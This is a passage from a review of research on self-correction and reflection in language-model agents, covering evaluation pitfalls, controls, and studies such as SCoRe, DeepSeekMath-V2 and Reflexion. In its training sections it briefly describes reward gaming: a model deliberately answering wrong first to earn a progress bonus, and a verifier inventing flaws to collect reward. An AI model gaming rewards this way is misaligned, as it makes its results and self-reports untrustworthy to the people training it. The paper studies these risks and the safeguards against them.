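The curve flattens because fewer tasks are left to solve. Its quick early rise and later plateau resemble a learning curve, even though the agent has learned nothing.

Dividing by the number of tasks still unsolved removes this effect only if all tasks are equally hard. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 10% chance in the other half, it again solves 30% on the first attempt. But it solves 24% of the remaining tasks on the second attempt, 19% on the third and 12% on the sixth, because mostly hard ones are left. Someone who saw these numbers might wrongly conclude that the agent's reflections were becoming less useful, even though it wrote no reflections.

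*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) tested agents that work with photographs on ten kinds of task, such as blurring the smallest object, with 200 images for each. A Gemini model planned the steps, and image-processing programs carried them out. A second Gemini model compared the image before and after. If it judged that the task had failed, it gave the planner a reason, and the planner made a new plan, for up to five attempts in all.

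Cumulative success was about 62% after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. Dixit describes this as diminishing returns from self-correction. The agent wasn't compared with one that retried without the explanations, and the curve alone is compatible with no learning at all. An agent that always solves 49% of the tasks, never solves 18%, and has a fixed 40% chance per attempt on each of the remaining 33% would reach 62%, 70%, 75%, 78% and 79% over five attempts, which matches every published point. This doesn't show that the agent failed to learn. Retrying without the explanations might have reached only 65% after five attempts, which would mean the explanations helped a great deal, or 85%, which would mean they did harm.

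The second Gemini model also decided when to stop, so its mistakes could push the curve up. If such a judge wrongly accepted a failed edit 5% of the time, an impossible task would have a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. Dixit also reports that the agent corrected 25% to 33% of its initial failures, depending on the task, which is inconsistent with the rise from 62% to 79%. That rise means it corrected 17 of every 38 failures, or about 45%.

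### Scores that can go down

Another approach is to have the agent play every round to the end and score each one, so that a bad round after a good one counts against it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 20 text games whose rules the agent has to discover. The agent plays the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. Each score is expressed as a percentage of a reference score for the game, which is the best possible score where the researchers could establish it and an estimate otherwise. They average these percentages over three independent runs to get a score yₜ for each round t, and use those scores to calculate two measures of improvement.

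Learning Gain compares the end with the beginning:

LG = mean of the last k scores − mean of the first k scores

Here k is the smaller of 3 and half the number of rounds, rounded down. With five rounds, k is 2, so the middle round isn't counted.

Learning Slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores:

LS = Σ(t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The bars mark averages over the rounds. Li and colleagues also report the mean score and the peak, which is the best score in each run, averaged over the runs. Four imaginary agents show how these measures can disagree:

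| Agent | Scores | Peak | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves gradually | 20, 30, 50, 40, 60 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 9 |
| Learns everything from round 1 | 20, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| Good from the start | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 20, 60, 10, 50, 30 | 60 | 34 | 0 | 1 |

The second agent is the best learner, since it needed only one round, but the first scores higher on both measures of improvement. The third may have nothing left to learn, or may be stuck at 60. Reports should therefore always include the mean or, better, the whole curve alongside Learning Gain and Learning Slope. The slope also depends on the number of rounds. A steady rise from 20 to 60 gives a slope of 10 over five rounds and 4.4 over ten.

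The peak has the same weakness as a curve of cumulative success, because one lucky round can raise it. When Claude Opus 5 played with no memory of earlier rounds, its peak was 53.4, its mean was 36.6 and its Learning Gain was −5.1. An agent without memory cannot learn or forget between rounds, so the −5.1 roughly indicates how far chance alone can move Learning Gain.

### Controls for a sound test

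The measures above become evidence of learning only in comparison with something else. A sound test of reflection needs at least five controls:

1. Memory-free retry. The baseline agent gets as many attempts as the one that reflects. It should still sample its actions with some randomness, since an agent that repeats itself exactly is too easy to beat. The difference between the two curves estimates what reflection adds.

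2. Equal compute. If reflection doubles the cost of an attempt, three attempts with it should compete with six without. For the agent with a 30% chance per attempt, that raises the figure to beat from 66% to 88%. Bai and colleagues match the number of attempts and the limits on actions, but not calls or tokens, which they report separately.

3. A shared first attempt. No reflection exists before the first failure, so any difference on the first attempt is luck. With 100 tasks and a 40% chance on each, two identical agents will typically differ by about 7 points. Bai and colleagues avoid this by running the first attempt once and continuing from the same failures under every method.

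4. No oracle stopping. The program should not use the right answer to decide when to stop unless that information would also be available in real use. A coding agent may really have a set of tests to run, and can fairly stop when they pass. A model answering a factual question usually has nothing of the kind, so the test should score the answer it finally chooses to submit. Counting a question as solved because one of six answers was right assumes that somebody can tell which one.

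5. Uncertainty intervals. These should come from comparing the methods task by task. Bai and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their tasks, with replacement, and recalculated the difference each time, a method called the bootstrap. On 100 shopping tasks, one model solved 8 tasks with reflection that it missed without, and missed 2 that it otherwise solved. This is a gain of 6 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 12. Near-copies of a task should count as a single unit, which is why Bai and colleagues resampled 64 families of web tasks and not the 640 individual cases. Their intervals cover the choice of tasks but not the variation from running the models again, so the true uncertainty is larger.

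Harm rates need their own intervals because they often rest on a small part of the data. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,319 mathematics problems, but only 230 of its first answers were right. Zhang reports a harm rate of 19.1% for the model, with an interval from 14.2% to 24.3%. For a very accurate model, the recovery rate is more uncertain, because few of its first answers are wrong. GPT-4 gave only nine wrong answers in Huang and colleagues' sample, which would be far too few to measure its recovery rate even if the individual changes had been published.

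## Whether models can find and fix their errors without outside feedback

Most of the evidence against intrinsic self-correction comes from 2023 and 2024 models, including Huang and colleagues' finding that revision lowered every score once they removed the oracle labels. Researchers have since repeated the test with newer models and other tasks. They have also trained models to check and revise their own work, which has produced the best evidence for intrinsic self-correction.

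### Revision across 29 models

In September 2026 Zhang published results for 29 open models in 82 combinations of model and test. The tests were yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and questions about whether a pattern of correlations implies that one thing causes another (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in a little under half of the combinations: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

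Some gains were large, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause. But yes/no questions are an unusual test of correction, because a model can fix a wrong answer just by switching to the other one. If one answer is more common in the test, a model can also raise its score by giving that answer more often.

The wording of the instruction to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang showed 11 models their first answers to BoolQ questions with five different instructions for revising them. Average accuracy fell under all five, and fell least under a neutral instruction. More strongly worded instructions to change the answer led to additional changes, and more of these were harmful than helpful.

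Zhang also trained small classifiers to predict whether revision would help, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% when it revised only where the classifier predicted a benefit. Some of its revisions corrected errors, but more introduced them. Training a classifier requires known correct answers, however, and the one for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause eliminated that model's entire gain from revision. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every classifier was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

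### Missing answers that look like wrong ones

Scores may also rise after revision because some first attempts ended without an answer. If a model reaches its token limit before it states an answer, the scoring program marks the question wrong. A second call gives the model another chance to finish, and a correct answer then looks like a corrected error.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these effects by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

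Δ = Δ_content + Δ_recovered + Δ_lost

Δ_content covers the questions on which the program could read both answers. Δ_recovered counts right answers that replaced unreadable ones. Δ_lost counts right answers that were replaced by unreadable ones, and is zero or negative.

Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, after revising its answers, but only 0.8 of those points came from changes in content. The scoring program had been unable to read about a fifth of the first answers. Revision might also have fixed faulty reasoning in some of these, so Chen and colleagues kept all the text the model had written and forced it to end each response with a single letter. The gain fell to 5.3 points, so most of the original gain came from formatting.

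Of 13 tests on models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, 11 showed practically no change in content. In the other two, both on short trivia questions, revision brought a small real gain. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did change the content of their answers, but in five of six tests this made the answers worse overall. Two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, gained up to 27.5 points, none of it from changes in content, though that sample was small and had many unreadable answers. Chen and colleagues also switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen and Gemma models, so their results are weak evidence about models that reason at length.

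This casts doubt on some of Zhang's largest gains. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, but it started from 17.4%, which is low enough to suggest that many first answers were missing or unfinished. Zhang warns of a similar problem with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which ran out of tokens in about half of its first reasoning traces.

### Tasks whose answers are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks on which they expected revision to work. One was SAT, in which a model has to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. For example, (A or B) and (not A or C) is true if A and C are both true. Finding a solution to a long formula can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through each bracket. For contrast, they also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of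 expert-level questions. A model without the relevant knowledge has little to check its answer against on these questions.

Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction as shares of all questions. Converted into recovery and harm rates, their results are:

| Model | SAT, before and after | Recovery | Harm | Last Exam, before and after | Recovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
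| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

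Every score rose, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and kept nearly all of their right ones, as they should if their checking works. On the exam, Claude Haiku abandoned 77% of its right answers and still gained, because it had so few to begin with. This looks more like guessing again than finding errors. If a question has five options, a blind guess is right 20% of the time, so a model that starts at 11% can improve without detecting any errors.

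The SAT result differs from Stechly and colleagues' 2024 result on graph-colouring puzzles. Those puzzles were also easy to check, but GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own correct solutions. An easy check therefore helps only if the model can carry it out, as the newer models could on SAT.

Stav and colleagues found the same tendency within BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Two other models rated how easy each task's answers were to check, and these ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (ρ = 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match in rank). Ratings of how much reasoning a task needed correlated somewhat less (ρ = 0.54). Tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film, gained little or nothing.

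Revision can also lower performance on tasks with no single right answer. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved.

These results suggest that an agent buying a charger could recheck its choice and notice that a $24 item exceeds a $20 budget, since it only has to compare two numbers. Rechecking whether it picked the best charger would be less reliable.

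### The accuracy-correction paradox

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, from January 2026, reports that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors than weaker ones. The paper calls this the accuracy-correction paradox, since stronger models should correct more if checking depends on ability. Three older models each attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. For wrong solutions only, each model was then asked to judge whether its solution was correct, identify the faulty step, and give a better solution.

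| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Errors detected | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Errors corrected | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Corrected when given its own guess at the faulty step | 27% | 16% | 13% |
| Corrected within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

Claude corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected, so it must often have reached the right answer by solving the problem again. The test contained no correct solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%, which makes GPT-3.5's 82% hard to interpret. DeepSeek corrected eight errors with pointers to the faulty step and five without them, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the pointers hurt all three models. The models produced the pointers themselves, so the drop for the other two may only mean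 that they identified the wrong step.

The paper's evidence that stronger models make deeper errors comes from having the models classify their own mistakes. GPT-3.5 labeled 62% of its errors as calculation slips, which rechecking can catch. DeepSeek labeled 22% of its errors that way, and the rest as logic errors or misreadings of the problem. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody checked the labels, and DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't come from 30 errors, although they fit 4, 3 and 2 errors out of 9.

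The paradox may be due to chance. DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors and GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168, a difference of about 10 percentage points with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 25, which includes zero.

Even if the difference is real, it could arise because a model that gets 94% right fails mainly on problems that are unusually hard, ambiguous or faulty. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of the 500 problems, so that every model is marked wrong on them even after revising its answer. Those 10 would make up a third of DeepSeek's errors but only 6% of GPT-3.5's. Without them, DeepSeek would have corrected 5 of 20 errors (25%) and GPT-3.5 45 of 158 (28%), and the paradox would almost disappear.

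The results over three rounds also suggest that DeepSeek made some errors it could not fix. If each round repaired the same share of the remaining errors as the single correction did, GPT-3.5 would reach 61% and Claude 64%, close to what they achieved. DeepSeek would reach 42%, but it stopped at 20%. DeepSeek's errors may be deeper, or the problems it had left to solve may be harder, and the results fit both explanations equally well. Researchers could distinguish between them by comparing the models only on problems that all of them had failed.

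*Reflection or Re-Generation?*, from July 2026, found the reverse of the paradox. Models matched each answer to a mathematics question with one of four explanations, and a program then told them which choices were wrong. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model at first, corrected 41% of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%. Two less accurate models, Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B, corrected only 17%, which is worse than guessing. More accurate models can therefore also be better at correcting their errors, at least when they don't have to find them first.

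Without that signal, the models in this experiment still revised their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones. They had some ability to detect errors, but it didn't raise their scores. *AhaPro* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can fail after noticing a conflict: it may not find a better hypothesis, or it may find one and not adopt it.

Small models have trouble diagnosing their errors even when they are given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solution and the correct answer, had them write a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then had them retry the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4%, and gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer. Since the models retried only questions they had missed, some of that gain may come simply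 from having a second try. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan also read the hints and found many that were too general or contradicted themselves.

### Why training on corrections failed, and how SCoRe differs

One way to teach a model to correct its own errors is to train it on examples of successful correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, STaR, they kept only the model's own two-step attempts that went from a wrong answer to a right one. In another, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problem.

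The STaR model still changed many right answers to wrong ones, because all its training examples began with a wrong answer. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which both the first answer and the revision were right, the STaR model gained only 0.4 points from revision, and the Pair-SFT model stopped changing its answers altogether.

They identified two causes. The first is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learns from and the data it later receives. The training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of old errors but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second cause is behaviour collapse. A model can do equally well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and repeating it, which is easier to learn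 than correction.

Reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh attempts removes the mismatch but not the collapse. Kumar and colleagues therefore developed SCoRe, which trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty holds its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't succeed by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to make a different second one. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, with a bonus for progress:

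bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, and leaving out the penalties that keep the model near its starting point, the total reward is:

| First answer → second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |

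Without the bonus, a model gets the same reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one as for changing a wrong answer to a right one. With the bonus, it could in theory get the most reward by deliberately answering wrong first and then correcting itself. There is no sign of this in mathematics, where 60.0% of first answers were right with or without the bonus.

The model needs the right answers in training but receives no verdict when Kumar and colleagues test it. On 500 mathematics problems, the results were:

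| Model | First answer | Second answer | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. In mathematics, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Most of this, 14.4 points, came from SCoRe teaching the model to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers.

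Some of the improvement also came from better first answers. A model trained in the same way to give only one answer reached 61.8%, so the full procedure added 2.6 points, or 13 problems. Programming gave better evidence of repair. On HumanEval, SCoRe's first programs were slightly worse than the original model's (52.4% against 53.7%), but revision raised its score to 64.6%. SCoRe repaired about 32% of its wrong programs, compared with 17% for the original model, and its harm rate was 6%, compared with 9%.

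Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with fresh attempts, allowing 32 solutions per mathematics problem in both cases. A majority vote among 32 independent answers gained 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and revising each once gained 10.5. Huang and colleagues had found that multi-agent debate did worse than a majority vote, so training seems to have made revision more useful.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the honest self-assessment

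SCoRe rewards the final answer and leaves the model to work out how to check it. Rewarding the final answer isn't enough for mathematical proofs, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by a false argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model asked to prove something and grade its own proof tended to declare it correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws, so they set out to train the model directly to check proofs.

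1. Mathematicians graded proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier, itself a language model, learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the grade.
2. The verifier could earn full reward by giving the right grade and inventing the flaws. A second model, the meta-verifier, therefore learned to judge whether the listed flaws existed and justified the grade. With its judgements added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
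3. A prover learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it in the verifier's format. The verifier graded the proof, and its grade also served to test the assessment.

If s is the verifier's grade, s′ the grade the prover gives itself, and m the quality of the prover's assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is:

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

A prover that presents a fatally flawed proof as perfect scores 0. If it admits the failure and describes the flaws accurately, it scores 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The prover therefore does best if it finds and removes flaws before submitting.

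Shao and colleagues tested whether a model could find and fix errors in its own proofs, using 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, graded it, and tried again with the proof and its assessment in the prompt, until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. Raising the limit from one attempt to eight substantially increased the average grade of the final proofs. The model also ran 32 separate chains of attempts on each problem. The proofs it graded highest were much better than the average, so its grades were useful for picking out better proofs.

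The verifier that graded this experiment had also trained the prover, so the prover might have learned to write proofs that the verifier overrates. Results graded by human experts are better evidence. In those tests, the same model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports that on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, the model scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half.

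DeepSeekMath-V2's corrections were intrinsic, because the model had no proof-checking program or answer key when in use. Its verifier did not count as outside feedback either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a critique does not become external evidence just because a separate call to a model produced it. The corrections are consistent with the argument that rereading adds no information, since the experts' judgements had entered the weights during training and the model used them to find flaws it had missed while writing.

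Part of the gain may come from the extra tokens available over repeated attempts. Shao and colleagues note that the prover often identified its proof as invalid but reached its limit of 128,000 tokens before it could repair it. Each refinement gave it a new allowance of tokens. The researchers did not compare eight successive attempts with eight independent ones.

### What prompts can draw out of reasoning models

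Models can find and fix some of their own errors without special training in self-correction. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* uses prompts to make a model check and refine its own proofs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the procedure solved five of the six Olympiad problems. The best of 32 single solutions from each model had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. The procedure involved no further training, but all three were reasoning models, whose earlier training may already have taught them to check long arguments. Six problems are also a small sample.

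*Discover and Prove* (2026) shows how such gains level off. Its system first searches for the answer to a problem, checking itself for a limited number of rounds, before it attempts a formal proof. The number of problems for which it found the answer was:

| Problem set | No self-checking | Up to 10 rounds | Up to 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (340 problems) | 265 | 292 | 293 |
| CombiBench (45) | 29 | 32 | 32 |
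| FIMO-Hard (70) | 38 | 43 | 43 |

A problem counted as solved if any of 32 runs succeeded, so these figures don't show that the system could pick out the right answer.

On short questions, newer models have not gained from being asked to review their answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% on the multiple-choice mathematics test, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. The paper states that revision never significantly beat a fresh answer for the five older models, but its results contain one exception, on questions about the order of events, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without.

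The contrast with proofs probably arises because drafts differ in how much a model can check. A capable model can test a proof's dozens of steps one at a time, and it can test a proposed SAT solution clause by clause. A multiple-choice answer with a two-sentence comment contains almost nothing to test, so the model can only answer the question again.

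## Whether written reflections help more than simply trying again

Many agents don't have to detect their own failures because the environment shows them, such as when a test fails or a shop rejects an order. A separate question is whether a written account of the failure helps an agent that knows it has failed more than simply trying again.

An agent can score higher after reflection without having understood its mistake. The gain may come from having another attempt, from the information that its last approach failed, from a longer prompt, or from notes that reveal the answer. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing or removing one at a time.

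### Knowing only that the answer was wrong

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, made an early attempt to test whether written reflections help more than simply trying again. They gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten sets. After a wrong answer, the model wrote a reflection and tried again. The reflections ranged from a few keywords to a step-by-step solution. In a condition called Retry, they told the model only that its answer was wrong before it tried again.

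Scores rose in every condition, including Retry. Explanations, instructions and solutions raised them more than keywords, general advice or being told only that the answer was wrong. This looks like evidence that content matters, but the models could see the correct answer when they wrote their reflections, which an agent that has just failed at a real task cannot. Renze and Guven deleted the answer itself from the text, but they acknowledge that the remaining explanations still pointed towards it.

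The reported significance (p < 0.001) also means little here. The test they used compares b, the number of answers that went from wrong to right, with c, the number that went from right to wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The models retried only wrong answers, so c, the number of answers that changed from right to wrong, was zero by design, and χ² equals b, the number that changed from wrong to right. Eleven corrections by chance in 1,000 questions would have been enough for a statistically significant result.

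To explain the Retry result, Renze and Guven suggest that a model told of its failure either takes more care or picks its second most likely option. On a question with four options, ruling one out raises the chance that a blind guess is correct from 25% to 33%. A test of reflection should therefore also tell the comparison agent when its answer was wrong.

### Six attempts with and without notes

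In September 2026, Bai and colleagues published the most careful comparison for agents so far, using two environments. MiniWoB consists of small web tasks, such as logging in or booking a flight, and the agent gets a fresh version of the task on each new attempt. In WebShop, the simulated store, the agent retries the same shopping request. All the methods started from the same first attempt, and the agent had up to six attempts in total.

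The baseline was a memory-free retry. In this version of Reflexion, the agent saw all its earlier reflections on each new attempt. The other two methods came from systems that normally learn across many tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single sheet of notes, while ACE adds entries to a growing playbook. Bai and colleagues restricted both to failures within the current task, so the results don't show how well the original systems work. The share of tasks solved within six attempts was:

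| Environment and model | Retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

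Reflexion beat retry in four of the six settings and did worse in both settings with GLM. Only one difference, GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25), is clearly larger than chance would explain. This gain is notable because Shinn and colleagues gave up on WebShop in 2023 after seeing no improvement.

Across all three methods, 6 of the 18 intervals exclude zero. Four show gains, and two, both from Dynamic Cheatsheet with GLM, show losses. If notes never made any difference, about one interval in 18 would exclude zero by chance. The comparisons aren't independent because they share a baseline, but notes probably do help in some settings and hurt in others.

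Reflexion's average effect was positive but small. Across the six settings, the agents failed 843 tasks on the first attempt. Retry recovered 372 of these (44%) on later attempts, and Reflexion recovered 414 (49%).

On WebShop, Reflexion used 2.1 to 3.6 times as many tokens per task as retry, partly because its attempts were longer. GPT-5.4 nano took about 3.6 actions per attempt without reflections and 6.2 with them, and the other two models also took more. The reflections may therefore have helped partly by making the agent browse longer before buying. Longer attempts can't be the whole explanation, since GLM's attempts also became longer and its score fell. The results also don't show whether reflection works better than using the same number of tokens on more retries.

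### How a wrong diagnosis uses up the remaining attempts

A failed attempt usually has several possible explanations. If the agent that bought the $24 charger attributes the failure to its search words, it may try new words every time and still sort by rating. An agent with no memory of earlier attempts isn't influenced by that explanation, so it may happen to sort by price.

In one WebShop task, the agent bought a kosher sea salt that earned only half the available reward. With Reflexion, it bought the same salt on all five remaining attempts. In another task, the agent chose the right shade of a make-up foundation, MN4, but the purchase still failed. On its second attempt, the Reflexion agent switched to a different product without that shade. It then bought the original product in MN4 four more times. The correct purchase was a different product in MN4, which it never tried.

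Bai and colleagues picked these cases to show the problem clearly, so the cases don't indicate how common it is. Reflection did help in the first task of the set, which they chose without regard to the outcome. The Reflexion agent succeeded on its third attempt, while the agent that simply retried failed all six of its attempts.

A small calculation shows why the same notes can help at first and hurt later. Suppose a plain retry has a 20% chance of success each time. A reflection has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each later attempt succeeds with probability 60%, and if it is wrong, with probability 2%, because the agent keeps following it. After k further attempts, the chances of having succeeded are:

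with reflection: 0.5(1 − 0.4ᵏ) + 0.5(1 − 0.98ᵏ)

without: 1 − 0.8ᵏ

| Further attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 31% | 44% | 50% | 53% | 54% |
| Plain retry | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 67% |

Reflection works better than simply trying again when an agent has one or two attempts left, but worse when it has four or five. This result rests on the extreme assumption that the agent never drops a wrong diagnosis. An agent that revised its diagnosis after each failure would do better, and a cycle of prediction and belief revision is meant to produce such revisions.

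Bai and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of fixation with a method called VEX². After each failure, a language model lists several possible plans, divides the remaining attempts among them and recommends one for the next attempt. For the foundation, the model assigned three attempts to a different product, two to checking the options of the current one and none to repeating the purchase. The agent kept the shade, changed the product and succeeded on its second attempt.

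VEX² beat retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 points on WebShop. The interval for the difference excludes zero in four of them. With GPT-5.4 nano, VEX² was only about a point better than Reflexion, which could be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of keeping alternatives open, because the VEX² prompt includes three worked examples and the number of attempts left.

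### Showing reflections only some of the time

To study fixation more directly, Bai and colleagues reused two of Reflexion's original tests, the simulated household ALFWorld and the HotPotQA questions. GPT-4o mini chose the actions. The agent wrote a reflection after each failure, but a random draw before the next attempt determined whether it would see its stored reflections. The probability of withholding them was 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the condition. In two other conditions, the agent either always saw its reflections or never did.

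| Reflections shown | Always | 75% | 50% | 25% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks, six attempts | 76.1% | 81.3% | 77.6% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, five attempts | 49% | 45% | 49% | 46% | 50% |

With the newer model, the memory-free agent gained 14 points on HotPotQA just by trying again, rising from 36% to 50%. The agent that always received its reflections was one or two points ahead on attempts two to four but finished one point behind. Shinn and colleagues had reported a gain of about 20 points from Reflexion on this benchmark.

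On ALFWorld, an agent that always saw its reflections improved quickly and then stopped improving. By the third attempt it had solved 76.1% of tasks, compared with 67.2% for the memory-free agent. It then made three more attempts at each of the 32 remaining tasks and solved none, while the memory-free agent solved ten more tasks over the same three rounds. This looks like the pattern in the calculation above, although the tasks left unsolved after three attempts with reflection may also be harder than those left after three without it.

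Showing the agent its reflections three times in four gave the best result, 81.3%, but this is weak evidence that occasionally withholding reflections helps. The advantage over always showing them was 5.2 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 14.2. The only clear difference was between this schedule and never showing reflections. Success averaged over the six attempts was 7.1 points higher with the schedule, with an interval from 0.9 to 13.3. On HotPotQA, the same schedule gave the lowest score.

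Bai and colleagues also point out that the schedules solved different tasks. On ALFWorld, the best schedule solved 33 of the 58 tasks that the agent had failed at first, while the five schedules together solved 49. This is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it seems, because five runs of the same plain retry would also solve different tasks by chance, and so would solve more together than any single run.

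Agents that could see their reflections were less likely to repeat a failed attempt exactly. On ALFWorld, agents repeated the exact actions of an earlier failed attempt 37.6% of the time when they couldn't see their reflections and 10.9% when they could. On HotPotQA, the rate fell from 20.0% to 4.9%. None of 461 exact repeats succeeded. Reflections may therefore help partly by stopping the agent from doing the same thing twice, which doesn't require diagnosing the failure. A retry that sampled actions more randomly, or that included a list of failed action sequences to avoid, would be a harder baseline to beat, but Bai and colleagues tested neither.

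### Reflections about the wrong problem

If the content of a reflection matters, replacing it with a reflection on some other problem should remove the benefit. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, ran this test as part of a training method. Their model first attempts a task, learns the outcome and writes a reflection of two to five points. It then attempts the task again without the reflection. For each token of the new attempt, the program calculates how much more likely the same model would have been to write it with the reflection in its prompt:

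reward = log P(token | reflection, task, text so far) − log P(token | task, text so far)

Training makes tokens with a high reward more likely. The finished model works without reflections, so this experiment measures how much a model learns from reflections, not how much they help on the next attempt.

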